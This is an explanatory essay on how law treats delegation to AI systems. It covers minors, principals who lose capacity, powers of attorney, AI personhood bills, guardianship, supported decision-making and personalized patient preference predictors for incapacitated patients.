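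A parent's consent doesn't necessarily make a sale final, either. Craig Traylor could cancel his contract even though his mother had signed it. Sellers who want certainty would do better to make the parent the buyer.

### Maturity or a birthday?

All these rules set fixed ages, but English law on medical treatment is more flexible. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Victoria Gillick, who wanted to stop doctors from giving her daughters contraception without her consent before they turned 16. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make that particular decision. A child who meets this test is called Gillick competent.

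The same idea has some appeal for AI agents. A 17-year-old who has managed her own wages for two years is very different from a 9-year-old, and she will be on her own at 18 whether or not she has practiced. Young people already rely on AI for more than homework. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third of those users had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. Younger teenagers were more likely to trust its advice, with 27% of those aged 13 and 14 doing so, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

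That difference fits the idea that judgment grows gradually, but it is small, and trusting advice is not always a mistake. The survey also asked about advice rather than delegation. A girl who asks a chatbot whether to quit the swim team is seeking advice, since she still has to tell the coach herself.

Using Gillick's test for purchases is a problem because the seller would apply it. A doctor meets the patient and judges one treatment at a time, whereas a game company would be judging thousands of strangers and would earn more by finding them mature. Preston and Crowther add that case-by-case tests favor businesses, which go to court often, over minors, who don't. Skill with technology is also a poor guide to maturity. Preston argues that a teenager who is quick with software may be all the more careless about what it commits them to.

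Being found mature lets a patient under 16 agree to treatment she otherwise couldn't. The 15-year-old, by contrast, can already buy gems, and his age gives him the right to change his mind. If a court found him mature enough to be bound, he would lose that right and gain little, except that some sellers might be more willing to deal with him.

So the right to cancel should end at a fixed age, while the agent's powers could grow as the child does. A parent is better placed than a company to judge how fast they should grow. She might let the agent suggest purchases when her child is 13, spend $20 a month at 15, and spend most of the child's paycheck at 17.

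It is less obvious that parents should be the judge when a teenager wants private advice. The Gillick case was about girls who might not see a doctor at all if their parents had to know. Under the Senate bill, a mother with a family account could read everything her 16-year-old daughter had asked a chatbot about contraception, even though she wouldn't need that access to control what her daughter's agent can spend.

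## What happens when the delegator loses capacity, and can AI serve as attorney or guardian?

Over the next two years, a woman with early dementia who shops through an AI agent will probably become less able to supervise it, while a teenager will become more able. Under the ordinary law of agency, a human helper's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, though often not until the helper finds out. A durable power of attorney stays in force after the principal loses capacity. An AI can't hold one in the United States or in England and Wales, but a company often can, and it could use software to do most of the work.

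Suppose the woman of 72 sets up an AI agent while she still has capacity. It pays her bills and trades shares in a $60,000 account at a broker that allows such agents. Two years later she no longer understands what a share is, and her daughter doesn't know the agent exists. It keeps paying her electricity bill every month and trading most weeks.

### When the principal loses capacity

If a nephew had been doing this for her, his authority would have depended on her capacity. *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) explains the traditional theory that an agent should represent only someone who can understand and approve or disapprove of what the agent does. Under that theory, the nephew should have no authority once she can no longer do this.

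The nephew, or the people he deals with, may not know that the delegator has lost capacity. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband who had let his wife buy on his credit became insane. A tradesman who didn't know this kept supplying her, and after the husband recovered, the English Court of Appeal made the husband pay. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the same court put the loss on the agents, solicitors who had defended a lawsuit without knowing that their client was by then certified as of unsound mind. They had to pay the other side's costs themselves because, by acting for him, they had implicitly promised that they had authority to do so. Higgins wrote in 1961 that attempts to reconcile the two decisions had, if anything, added to the confusion.

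Mukatis (1983), in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, criticized the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Agency for treating a principal's incapacity like death, which generally ended an agent's authority without notice. Under section 3.08 of the third Restatement, loss of capacity still ends actual authority, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. The same rule protects third parties who deal with the agent. Because dementia has no clear starting point, an agent's authority might last well into it.

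In *Campbell v. United States* (1981), a father had given his son a full power of attorney while in good health. On December 9, 1976, the father had a cerebral hemorrhage. The next day the son used his father's money to buy a $200,000 Treasury bond at a large discount. Bonds of this type could be used at face value to pay the owner's estate tax, so buying one at a discount shortly before death saved the estate money. The father died within a month. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the son's authority had already ended, but the court upheld the purchase. It stressed that the son couldn't have been certain how long the incapacity would last.

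Meiklejohn estimates that the estate probably saved about $20,000, and complains that courts don't adequately explain in decisions like this one why they uphold some transactions and not others. In this case, the tax authorities were objecting and the purchase had helped the family. A court might have been less willing to uphold the purchase if the son had lost the money.

### Notice to a machine

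If the woman's AI agent is a tool, as courts will probably hold, it has no authority to lose and section 3.08 doesn't apply. Courts don't seem to have settled whether she is then bound by contracts that the software makes after she loses capacity. An electricity company could argue that she made her decision at the start, while she still had capacity, just as she might have set up a monthly bank payment. Her daughter could reply that each trade is a new contract, and that her mother can cancel it if the broker had reason to know of her condition.

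The electricity company's argument is good for bills but weaker for trades, because the woman decided to keep her electricity on but never decided to buy shares in a company that the software picked two years later. The bills also matter less, because people who lack capacity generally owe a reasonable price for necessaries anyway. The trades could cost her the whole account, and a broker who suspected nothing would have a good chance of holding her to them.

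A nephew would eventually have realized that something was wrong. The AI company may have stored hundreds of messages in which she asks the same question, but it is unclear whether that counts as notice if no employee has read them. Under Michigan's power of attorney statute, an organization that works through employees has actual knowledge of a fact only if the employee conducting the transaction has it. If courts applied a similar rule to an AI company, it could avoid having actual knowledge of a user's dementia by leaving everything to software.

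A rule like the one in *Yonge v Toynbee* would remove that advantage by making the company liable for trades made after she lost capacity, whether or not anyone there knew. The rule was harsh on the solicitors in that case, but a company with millions of users can spread the cost and ask each of them to renew the permission every few months. One drawback is that the company might refuse customers over 70. A court would also have to find that the company had vouched for her authority, which the company will no doubt deny in its terms of service.

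She may also owe the company its monthly fee. Inner Temple Library's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Childrens University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) reports an English case in which the judge held that a client's incapacity ended her solicitor's authority but did not automatically end the contract between them. By the same reasoning, her subscription could continue after she loses the ability to use it.

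### How durable powers changed the rule

Under the old rule, the nephew lost his authority to act for his aunt when she lost capacity, just as she began to need his help. The General Assembly of Virginia changed this with *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (1954), which allowed a power of attorney to survive the maker's disability if the document stated that it would.

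The Uniform Probate Code, a model law for the states, adopted the idea in 1969. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)*, the aim was an inexpensive arrangement for people whose modest assets didn't justify a trust or a guardianship. The Code's drafters called it "senility insurance." By 1986 nearly every state allowed durable powers. According to Hook and Johnson's *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, the law then grew from brief amendments into a comprehensive statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006. The default has also changed. In Michigan, a power that the maker signs before a notary or two witnesses is now durable unless it expressly provides otherwise.

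A durable power lets the nephew keep acting after the woman loses capacity, but she can no longer supervise him, and that supervision justified his authority in the first place. To make up for this, the Michigan statute requires him to keep records, act loyally and take the care that a prudent person would take with someone else's property. If a court later appoints someone to manage the woman's property, the nephew must answer to that person too. Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 709.2109* is more restrictive and generally suspends a power of attorney as soon as anyone asks a court to find the maker incapacitated, although close relatives can keep acting unless someone files a further motion.

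If the woman ticked an app's box marked "keep going if I become ill," that would not create a durable power of attorney in Michigan. She would need a notary or witnesses, and someone legally able to receive the power.

### Could an AI hold a durable power?

Software can't be an agent under the general law of agency or under the power of attorney statutes. Michigan's version of the uniform act defines an agent as a "person" to whom the maker grants authority. An AI system doesn't qualify because a person must be an individual, a corporation or some other legal or commercial entity.

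Section 10 of England's Mental Capacity Act is narrower. The holder of a lasting power of attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over or, if the power covers only property and money, a trust corporation. So no company can hold a power over someone's medical treatment.

Even without these definitions, software would struggle with the duties. Michigan requires anyone who holds a durable power of attorney to sign an acknowledgment of the duties before starting. An AI agent could add a signature to the form, but a signature counts only if the signer intends to authenticate the document, and nobody could hold the software to it afterward. Some of the duties would suit software very well. For example, it could record every payment to the cent, which many relatives in this role don't do.

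These rules prevent an AI from holding the power, but they don't guarantee that a human makes the decisions. Suppose a company with human directors accepts the woman's power of attorney in Michigan and has its software choose every trade. The definition of "agent" allows this because the company is a "person." The company might need a license to manage her money, and it would have to supervise the software with proper care. It would owe her all the duties of an agent, and she or her family could sue it. This may be the most likely way for an AI to end up running the affairs of someone with dementia, and it is much better for her than an app whose developer has promised her nothing.

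More often, a daughter will hold the power of attorney and use an AI to help, and a court would probably treat the AI's actions as her own. She can safely let it sort the mail, spot a bill her mother has paid twice and draft the yearly accounts. She could probably also let it pay regular bills below a limit, if she checks them. She should keep for herself any choice that depends on what her mother would expect, such as whether to sell the piano. The statute requires her to follow her mother's reasonable expectations if she knows them, and the AI will have only the information someone has given it.

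She also has to find out which AI agents her mother has running. She can then switch them off, or keep one as a tool under her supervision.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some lawmakers want to prevent AI from ever becoming a "person" under statutes like these. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, is one of the broadest attempts. Claggett has said he wants to keep AI out of roles that spouses often fill, such as holding a power of attorney or making medical decisions.

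The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. It doesn't mention powers of attorney, but denying personhood would have the effect Claggett wants wherever a statute requires the holder of a power of attorney to be a person. The bill would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's officer or manager. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law lets people set up a company that software controls. Such a company might be able to hold a power of attorney, and the ban on AI officers and managers could prevent that. The ban wouldn't affect an ordinary company whose human managers rely on software.

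H.B. 469's liability rules could burden the people the bill is meant to protect. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), users and owners would be responsible for harm an AI causes, and owners could be negligent if they failed to oversee it properly. The bill defines "owner" to include anyone who operates an AI system. A woman with dementia who had forgotten about her AI agent could therefore be negligent for not overseeing it.

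The bill hasn't become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, and listed no vote as of July 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term closes at the end of December 2026.

Utah's 2024 statute already forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, which it lists alongside animals, plants and bodies of water. Idaho and North Dakota have similar laws. For now, these laws change little about powers of attorney, because no American court treats AI as a person, but they do prevent judges from recognizing AI personhood without the legislature.

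### Guardianship

If someone loses capacity without having made a durable power of attorney, a court may have to appoint a guardian. A relative, a hospital or a public agency files a petition. The court notifies the person, considers medical evidence and holds a hearing. The guardian then decides what care the person receives and where they live, and in many states a separate conservator manages the money. Unlike an attorney, a guardian gets this power from a judge, so the person may never have agreed to it.

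Because guardianship takes so much away, it is supposed to be a last resort. *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement from AARP, the organization for older Americans, accepts it only when no less restrictive method can meet the person's needs. In England, judges must prefer making a single decision themselves to appointing a deputy, and must keep a deputy's powers as limited as is practical. Guardians usually have to report to the court, which can remove them. Courts can also reject a family member. ElderLawAnswers' *Son Named as Preferred Guardian Found Unsuitable* describes a 93-year-old Michigan woman who had wanted her son as her guardian. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the choice of a professional instead, because the son hadn't acted in her best interests in decisions about her care.

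Supervision is often much weaker in practice. The Associated Press read 2,200 guardianship files from around the country in 1986 and 1987. Kornicki (2026) reports in *In 1987, 67 reporters documented and proved guardianship is a failed system* that 48% of the files lacked at least one annual financial account, and that 49% of the people concerned hadn't attended their own hearing. Kornicki campaigns against guardianship and chooses her examples accordingly, but a later investigation also found poor supervision. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Kornicki (2026) notes in *Court-appointed guardianship abuse was found wherever the GAO looked* that in 12 of these cases the court had not overseen the guardian after the appointment. The investigators picked cases that had already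 ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they couldn't say how common such theft is.

Hospitals file many guardianship petitions, partly because they can't easily discharge a patient who has nobody to make decisions for them. The Chicago Tribune found that Chicago-area hospitals filed 369 in 18 months. After its reporting, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring background checks, certification and audits for private guardians (Kornicki, 2026, *The hospital called the court*).

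### The Michigan study

Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues published the University of Michigan study *Hospital-Initiated Guardianship for Older Adults* in November 2026. They reviewed the records of 236 patients over 60 whom the university's hospital had referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024.

*WHO GETS COMFORT* (Kornicki, 2026) reports that courts granted 91% of the guardianship petitions. Patients had been in the hospital for a month on average by the time it filed. Of the 211 who lived long enough to be assigned a guardian, just over half got someone they knew and the rest got a professional, according to *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE* (Kornicki, 2026). Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were much more likely to get a professional. Patients with no education beyond high school were more likely to be put under full rather than limited guardianship.

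Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, but only 20% returned there. Kornicki blames professional guardians, because 80% of the patients who had one did not go home. That is the same share as for the whole group, so on these figures the type of guardian seems to have made little difference. Many of these patients were probably too ill to live alone by then. The study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group of similar patients without guardians.

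Regardless of insurance, patients whose guardian knew them were much more likely to get palliative care, which focuses on comfort. A daughter may know that her father would rather be free of pain than have another operation. Patients with a relative nearby may also differ from the others in ways the records don't capture.

Michigan has no law that automatically lets a spouse or adult child make medical decisions, so some families end up in court only because a form is missing. *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care of highly vulnerable* (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, 2026) urges adults to sign an advance directive naming a decision-maker. The form costs little and would help anyone who has someone to name.

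### AI for people who have nobody

An estimated 70,000 to 330,000 older Americans lack capacity and have neither an advance directive nor anyone to decide for them, according to I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025). Heather Connors and colleagues surveyed 81 clinicians and 23 guardians in Massachusetts about such patients and found that 66% stayed in the hospital longer and 52% had to wait for palliative care (*Court appointed guardians for unrepresented patients*).

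An 81-year-old man with no living family might have a professional guardian who has dozens of other clients and sees him once a month. An AI could talk to him every day, notice that the pharmacy hasn't filled his prescription, read every line of his bank statement and remember that he hates being moved. It would have no debts of its own to pay with his savings. A defender of AI guardians can fairly compare the AI with this guardian rather than with a devoted daughter.

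But an AI guardian can't visit a ward and see a bedsore, and a judge can't fine it or send it to prison. A legislature could address the lack of penalties by making a company the guardian and requiring it to post a bond that the court could use to repay the ward. The company's interests would still be a problem, since a business that controls what the ward buys could profit from steering those purchases. *Trust & Will CEO Bets Big on AI Agents, Warns of Misuse* (Burgess, 2026) reports that Cody Barbo, who runs the estate-planning firm, is enthusiastic about AI agents but worries about "the predatory opportunities."

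An AI guardian might also do harm by being cheap and quick to appoint. Finding a human guardian is slow and expensive, which gives a hospital some reason to look first for a relative who could decide for the patient, or to wait and see whether the patient's confusion clears. The hospital would have less reason to do either if a guardian were free and available the same day. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* (2026), on young people with disabilities, describes ending a guardianship as a long, difficult process that often leaves at least part of it in place. A guardianship that began for a hospital's convenience could therefore last for years.

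It seems better to have AI check human guardians than replace them. Software could read every account that guardians file and alert a clerk to missing accounts and odd withdrawals. A mistake by the software would waste an hour of the clerk's time, whereas a mistake by a guardian could leave the man without his home. AI could also help the hospital committees that sometimes decide for patients like him. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) recommends that these committees gather all available evidence and guard against bias. Software is good at collecting evidence, but that doesn't show it can predict what a patient would want.

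### Could an AI be a supporter?

Many people who struggle with decisions don't need anyone to decide for them. In supported decision-making, a person chooses someone to help gather information, explain the options and tell others what the person has decided. The UN's disability committee prefers this to guardianship. Texas passed the first American statute on supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and well over a dozen states have followed. Under the Texas law, an adult with a disability signs the agreement voluntarily, before two witnesses or a notary. The supporter may help with decisions about housing, medical care or work, but may not make them.

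The Texas statute defines a supporter as an adult, so an AI can't sign as one. But people don't need a statute to ask a chatbot what a letter means, and an AI has advantages for this kind of help. It can explain a lease as many times as needed, and unlike the woman's son, it has no stake in whether she moves closer to him.

The danger is that she comes to agree with whatever the AI suggests. Suppose she is choosing between staying in her apartment and moving to a nursing home. If the AI lists the nursing home first, describes it warmly and asks "Shall I arrange a visit?", she may say yes without having made a choice. A human supporter can also steer her this way, but a friend who pushes too hard may annoy her, and other people may notice.

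To check whether she is still deciding, someone could present the same options on another day in a different order and see whether she gives the same answer. Her daughter could ask her to explain the choice without the AI in the room. They could also look at how often she rejects the AI's suggestions. If she has accepted all 200, the AI may know her extremely well, but more likely she has stopped choosing. The AI shouldn't be able to carry out the decision, at least for anything as serious as a move. She should tell the landlord herself or have a person do it.

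Good support could affect whether the law counts her as incapacitated. Under Michigan's power of attorney statute, one form of incapacity is an impairment in receiving information or making decisions "even with the use of technological assistance." If software reads her bills aloud, explains them and lets her decide which to pay, she may still be able to manage her own affairs in the statute's sense. If she can only approve the payments it proposes, the software is managing her affairs, and she needs a person with authority to supervise it.

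## Can AI speak for a patient who can no longer decide?

AI can probably guess what an unconscious patient would have wanted about as well as her relatives can. But even a correct guess is not her decision, and it deserves more weight if she agreed to its use while she still had capacity.

Suppose the 72-year-old woman has a severe stroke. She is in a coma and on a ventilator, and the doctors ask her daughter whether to restart her heart if it stops. The daughter doesn't know what to say, but she has ten years of her mother's emails.

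### Where doctors look for a patient's wishes

Doctors usually start with an advance directive, a document in which a person with capacity sets out which treatments she would want or refuse later. If she never wrote one, or hers doesn't cover what has happened, a surrogate tries to decide as she would have, which is called substituted judgment. If nobody can work that out, the surrogate and the doctors do what seems best for her. TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes the same order and notes that in an acute emergency doctors may have to act in her best interests.

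English law combines the last two steps. Its only test is the patient's best interests, but whoever applies it has to consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

Many people never write a directive, and no directive foresees everything, so many of the difficult decisions rely on substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a question of fact, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should carry out that decision. Software can help only with the question of fact.

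### How well relatives predict

Surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time, according to a review of 16 studies summarized in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, patients imagined that they had been in a coma for months after a stroke and were unlikely to wake. They said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers.

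These patients were well enough to answer questions, and what people choose when they imagine being in a coma may not be what they would want in a real one. Real surrogates are also frightened and tired, so their accuracy may be lower than 68%. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't help in the pooled results either, though *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which it did.

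Raw percentages can also flatter surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates were right 96% of the time, but nearly everyone wanted the drug. Only five patients would have refused it, and the surrogates spotted one of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

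kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since 195 of the patients and 195 of the surrogates said yes, chance agreement was about 95.1%. Kappa was therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another scenario, kappa was −0.02. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh given the 68% figure if chance means a coin toss, but it is close to what the stroke study found.

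*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, so surrogates may not be trying to predict what she would choose. Their own views about living with dementia also seem to affect what they recommend, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

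### Predicting from people like her

A population-based predictor uses other people's survey answers to estimate which treatments a patient would want. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014, and Funer and Hempeler describe how it would work in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers first survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with each answer. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters her characteristics and condition, and the model gives the probability that she would want a given treatment. It might estimate that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

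Shalowitz and colleagues tried a much cruder version that ignored the patient's characteristics. It predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would want it otherwise. Where a scenario gave no numbers, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than the ones they left out.

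A rule that used no personal information about the patient had been as accurate as people who might have known her for decades. But the rule is wrong only about people with unusual wishes. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule would be wrong about everyone who did. Adding personal characteristics should reduce such mistakes, but it could also lead a doctor to assume that a Catholic patient wants what most Catholics want.

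### A model of one person

Some critics objected that a prediction based on the patient's age and religion wouldn't respect her as an individual, even if it was accurate. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed a personalized version, known as the P4.

Developers would start with a general language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. They would then train it further, or "fine-tune" it, on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce what she would write. Developers could give her medical records more weight than her social media posts by repeating the records more often during training. A clinician would then describe her condition and ask the model what she would want, and the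 model would produce an answer, perhaps with a reason.

A simpler method is to leave the model unchanged and put the person's own words, such as a long interview transcript, into the prompt each time.

The P4 is still mostly a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend it against dozens of objections but acknowledge that they haven't finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

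### What the tests show

In August 2026, a personalized system called P4-DT reached 81.7% accuracy in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. This can't be fairly compared with the 68% for surrogates in general, because accuracy depends heavily on the questions. The accuracy of Shalowitz's surrogates rose from 68% to 78% with a different selection of scenarios. A fair comparison would need surrogates who answer the same questions about the same patients.

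Twelve patients is also a very small sample. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error on the average would be about 10 points, so the true average could be anywhere from 72% to 91%. Asking the same 12 patients more questions wouldn't narrow that range much. A study this small can show that a system is worth testing further, but not which kinds of patients it gets wrong.

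*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used a much larger sample of 1,811 Swiss people from a survey on aging. The researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used what a hospital's records would probably contain, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the developers had earlier criticized the P4. But the test covered only one question, and none of the models was a language model fine-tuned on a person's letters.

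Language models have mostly been tested on simulated patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues ran two such tests, with patients generated by a statistical model of real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, saw 28 of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and predicted 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time, but only 53% when it saw just five choices. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, which used choices between donor kidneys, it reached 80% after seeing five. Real people are probably less consistent than the simulated patients, and neither test included surrogates for comparison.

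*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that seeing 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney barely improved language models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A simple model trained on the same 20 examples did far better, with about 82% accuracy when people had to pick one of the patients, so the language models didn't make good use of the information they had.

Earp and colleagues are more hopeful about a study of 1,052 Americans, in which researchers gave a language model a two-hour interview with each person. The model scored about 85% at predicting their survey answers, and Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that score measures accuracy relative to how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports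 that a similar project reached 71.7% accuracy, which was 87.7% of people's own consistency. At the same ratio, a score of 85% would mean about 70% accuracy, which is close to the usual figure for surrogates.

People may also agree more readily with a predictor they helped to shape. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes a 2026 study in which 15 people told an AI what mattered to them and then worked through five scenarios. They agreed with the AI in 86.7% of decisions. Having each person choose before seeing the AI's recommendation was a good safeguard, but participants could also correct the AI between rounds, which a patient in a coma can't do.

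Predictions of what patients would want are very hard to test on the patients who need them. Earp and colleagues explain that patients who have lost capacity can't confirm a prediction, and some die without regaining it. Patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. A researcher developing such models with data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital, faces the same limit, according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. He wants the models to be right about two-thirds of the time, which would only match the accuracy of relatives.

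### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Earp and colleagues argue that critics compare the P4 with an ideal surrogate who doesn't exist. Relatives forget conversations and confuse their own wishes with the patient's, and some patients have no relatives at all. A P4 that was only as accurate as the patient's daughter could still be faster, and it might spare her the feeling that she alone had decided whether her mother would live. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to advise families and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision.

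Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) fails even when it is used only for advice. If the patient's writings contain evidence of what she would want, people should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will still give an answer, but it will be based on patterns in other people's text. The P4 then does the same thing as a population-based predictor, while its answer appears to be based on the patient herself.

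Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and has brain damage after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often wrote that she agreed. Recently she told a close friend in private that she had begun to doubt this. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view that appears most often. It would not account for when she wrote each message, to whom, or whether she feared being judged.

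Marchegiani would instead use AI to search what Alice had written. Her Patient Preference Retriever would find passages relevant to the decision, sort them into those for and against, and show each one word for word with its date and source. The family and the doctors would then weigh them.

This seems a better tool for the daughter with ten years of emails, because she can judge whether her mother was joking. But the retriever isn't neutral either. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might refuse life support, though many donors would want every chance to live. The retriever also exposes more private information, since a search for views on ventilators could turn up an affair and messages from people who never agreed to the search. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

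Her dilemma is also less clear-cut because evidence can be personal without being a statement about treatment. Suppose the emails never mention life support, but show that the woman twice left a hospital early, stopped taking a pill that made her drowsy, and turned down an operation that would have ended her gardening. Together, these choices suggest that she cares more about being alert and active than about living longer, though none of them settles much alone. A predictor might detect this pattern when a list of quotations would not reveal it.

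The two tools could work together. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its answer by citing an email in which the patient said he'd never want to be kept alive in a certain state. Someone can then check that email. If the model doesn't cite anything the patient wrote, the family should treat its answer as a guess about people in general.

### A correct guess is not a choice

The philosopher Marco Annoni raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. As Marchegiani reports it, respecting someone's autonomy requires that she expressed her preference through some act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. An inclination that software detects in her emails is not such an act. Funer and Hempeler similarly conclude that following a patient's deliberate statements respects her autonomy better than following even very accurate predictions, and they would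 rather see AI help people write directives.

Earp and colleagues reply that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) draws on what the patient herself said and did. That makes its prediction more personal, but the prediction still isn't her decision. A better reply is that a daughter's prediction isn't her mother's decision either, and doctors rely on such predictions every day. Someone has to decide whether to restart the patient's heart, and evidence of what she would have wanted is worth having even if she never chose.

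Annoni's objection shows why it matters whom the patient appointed. If she named her daughter as her surrogate, the daughter's authority comes from that choice, not from being the best predictor available. A hospital that overruled the daughter because software scored five points higher would be overruling the mother's choice. Surrogates seem to feel this strongly. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported such tools, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use the tools to deny expensive care.

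It also isn't entirely clear what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues think it should sometimes follow a patient's deeper values rather than the choice she would have made. If she would have refused a drip only because she was terrified of needles, they think the P4 should recommend the drip. That is sensible, but the tests count a prediction as correct when it matches what people choose, so a P4 that did this well would sometimes be marked wrong. This approach also gives the developers a say in which of her wishes count as really hers.

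### Predictions as evidence of what is good for her

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this dispute in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that impersonal information has no place in substituted judgment. They argue that predictions could still help when nobody knows what the patient wanted and doctors must then act in her best interests. They say such decisions are common in intensive care, and that AI could make them faster, more accurate and more consistent.

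A doctor has to decide whether a feeding tube would be good for the 81-year-old man with no living family. Without evidence from similar patients, the doctor will rely on a personal sense of what makes life worth living. It would help to know whether most people of the man's age with his condition find the tube bearable, and the doctor could use that information without claiming that the patient chose the tube.

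The data may be worse for some patients than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of a history of mistrust. A model can learn that pattern without learning which reason applies to a particular patient.

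### If she authorized it in advance

In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, the critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya accept Annoni's criticism and propose a P4-assisted living will. While the patient still has capacity, she formally consents to the use of a P4 and checks that the resulting living will fits her values. Shalowitz and colleagues made a related proposal in 2007, suggesting that people could state in a directive whether they wanted a surrogate or a population-based predictor to decide for them.

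If the woman reads the P4's answers to 30 scenarios, corrects four and signs the rest, she has written an ordinary advance directive with help. The answers are hers, so Annoni should have no objection. If she also instructs her doctors to follow the P4 in situations she never considered, she has chosen the method but not the answers. That is much closer to delegation. It resembles appointing her daughter to decide for her, except that her daughter could reconsider when she sees her.

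The law would probably treat the two differently. In England, an advance decision can refuse only treatment that the patient has specified, so an instruction to withhold whatever the software rejects is unlikely to bind anyone. Software also can't hold a power of attorney. The patient could appoint her daughter and ask her in writing to consult the P4. Its prediction would then be evidence of the patient's wishes, and her daughter would be responsible for the decision.

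Advance authorization also makes the predictor easier to test. The woman could answer 20 new scenarios before seeing the P4's predictions, then compare the two to learn how accurately it predicts her choices. If it gets only 12 right, she shouldn't sign. Her consent should name the version she tested, because an update could change the predictions when she can no longer notice.

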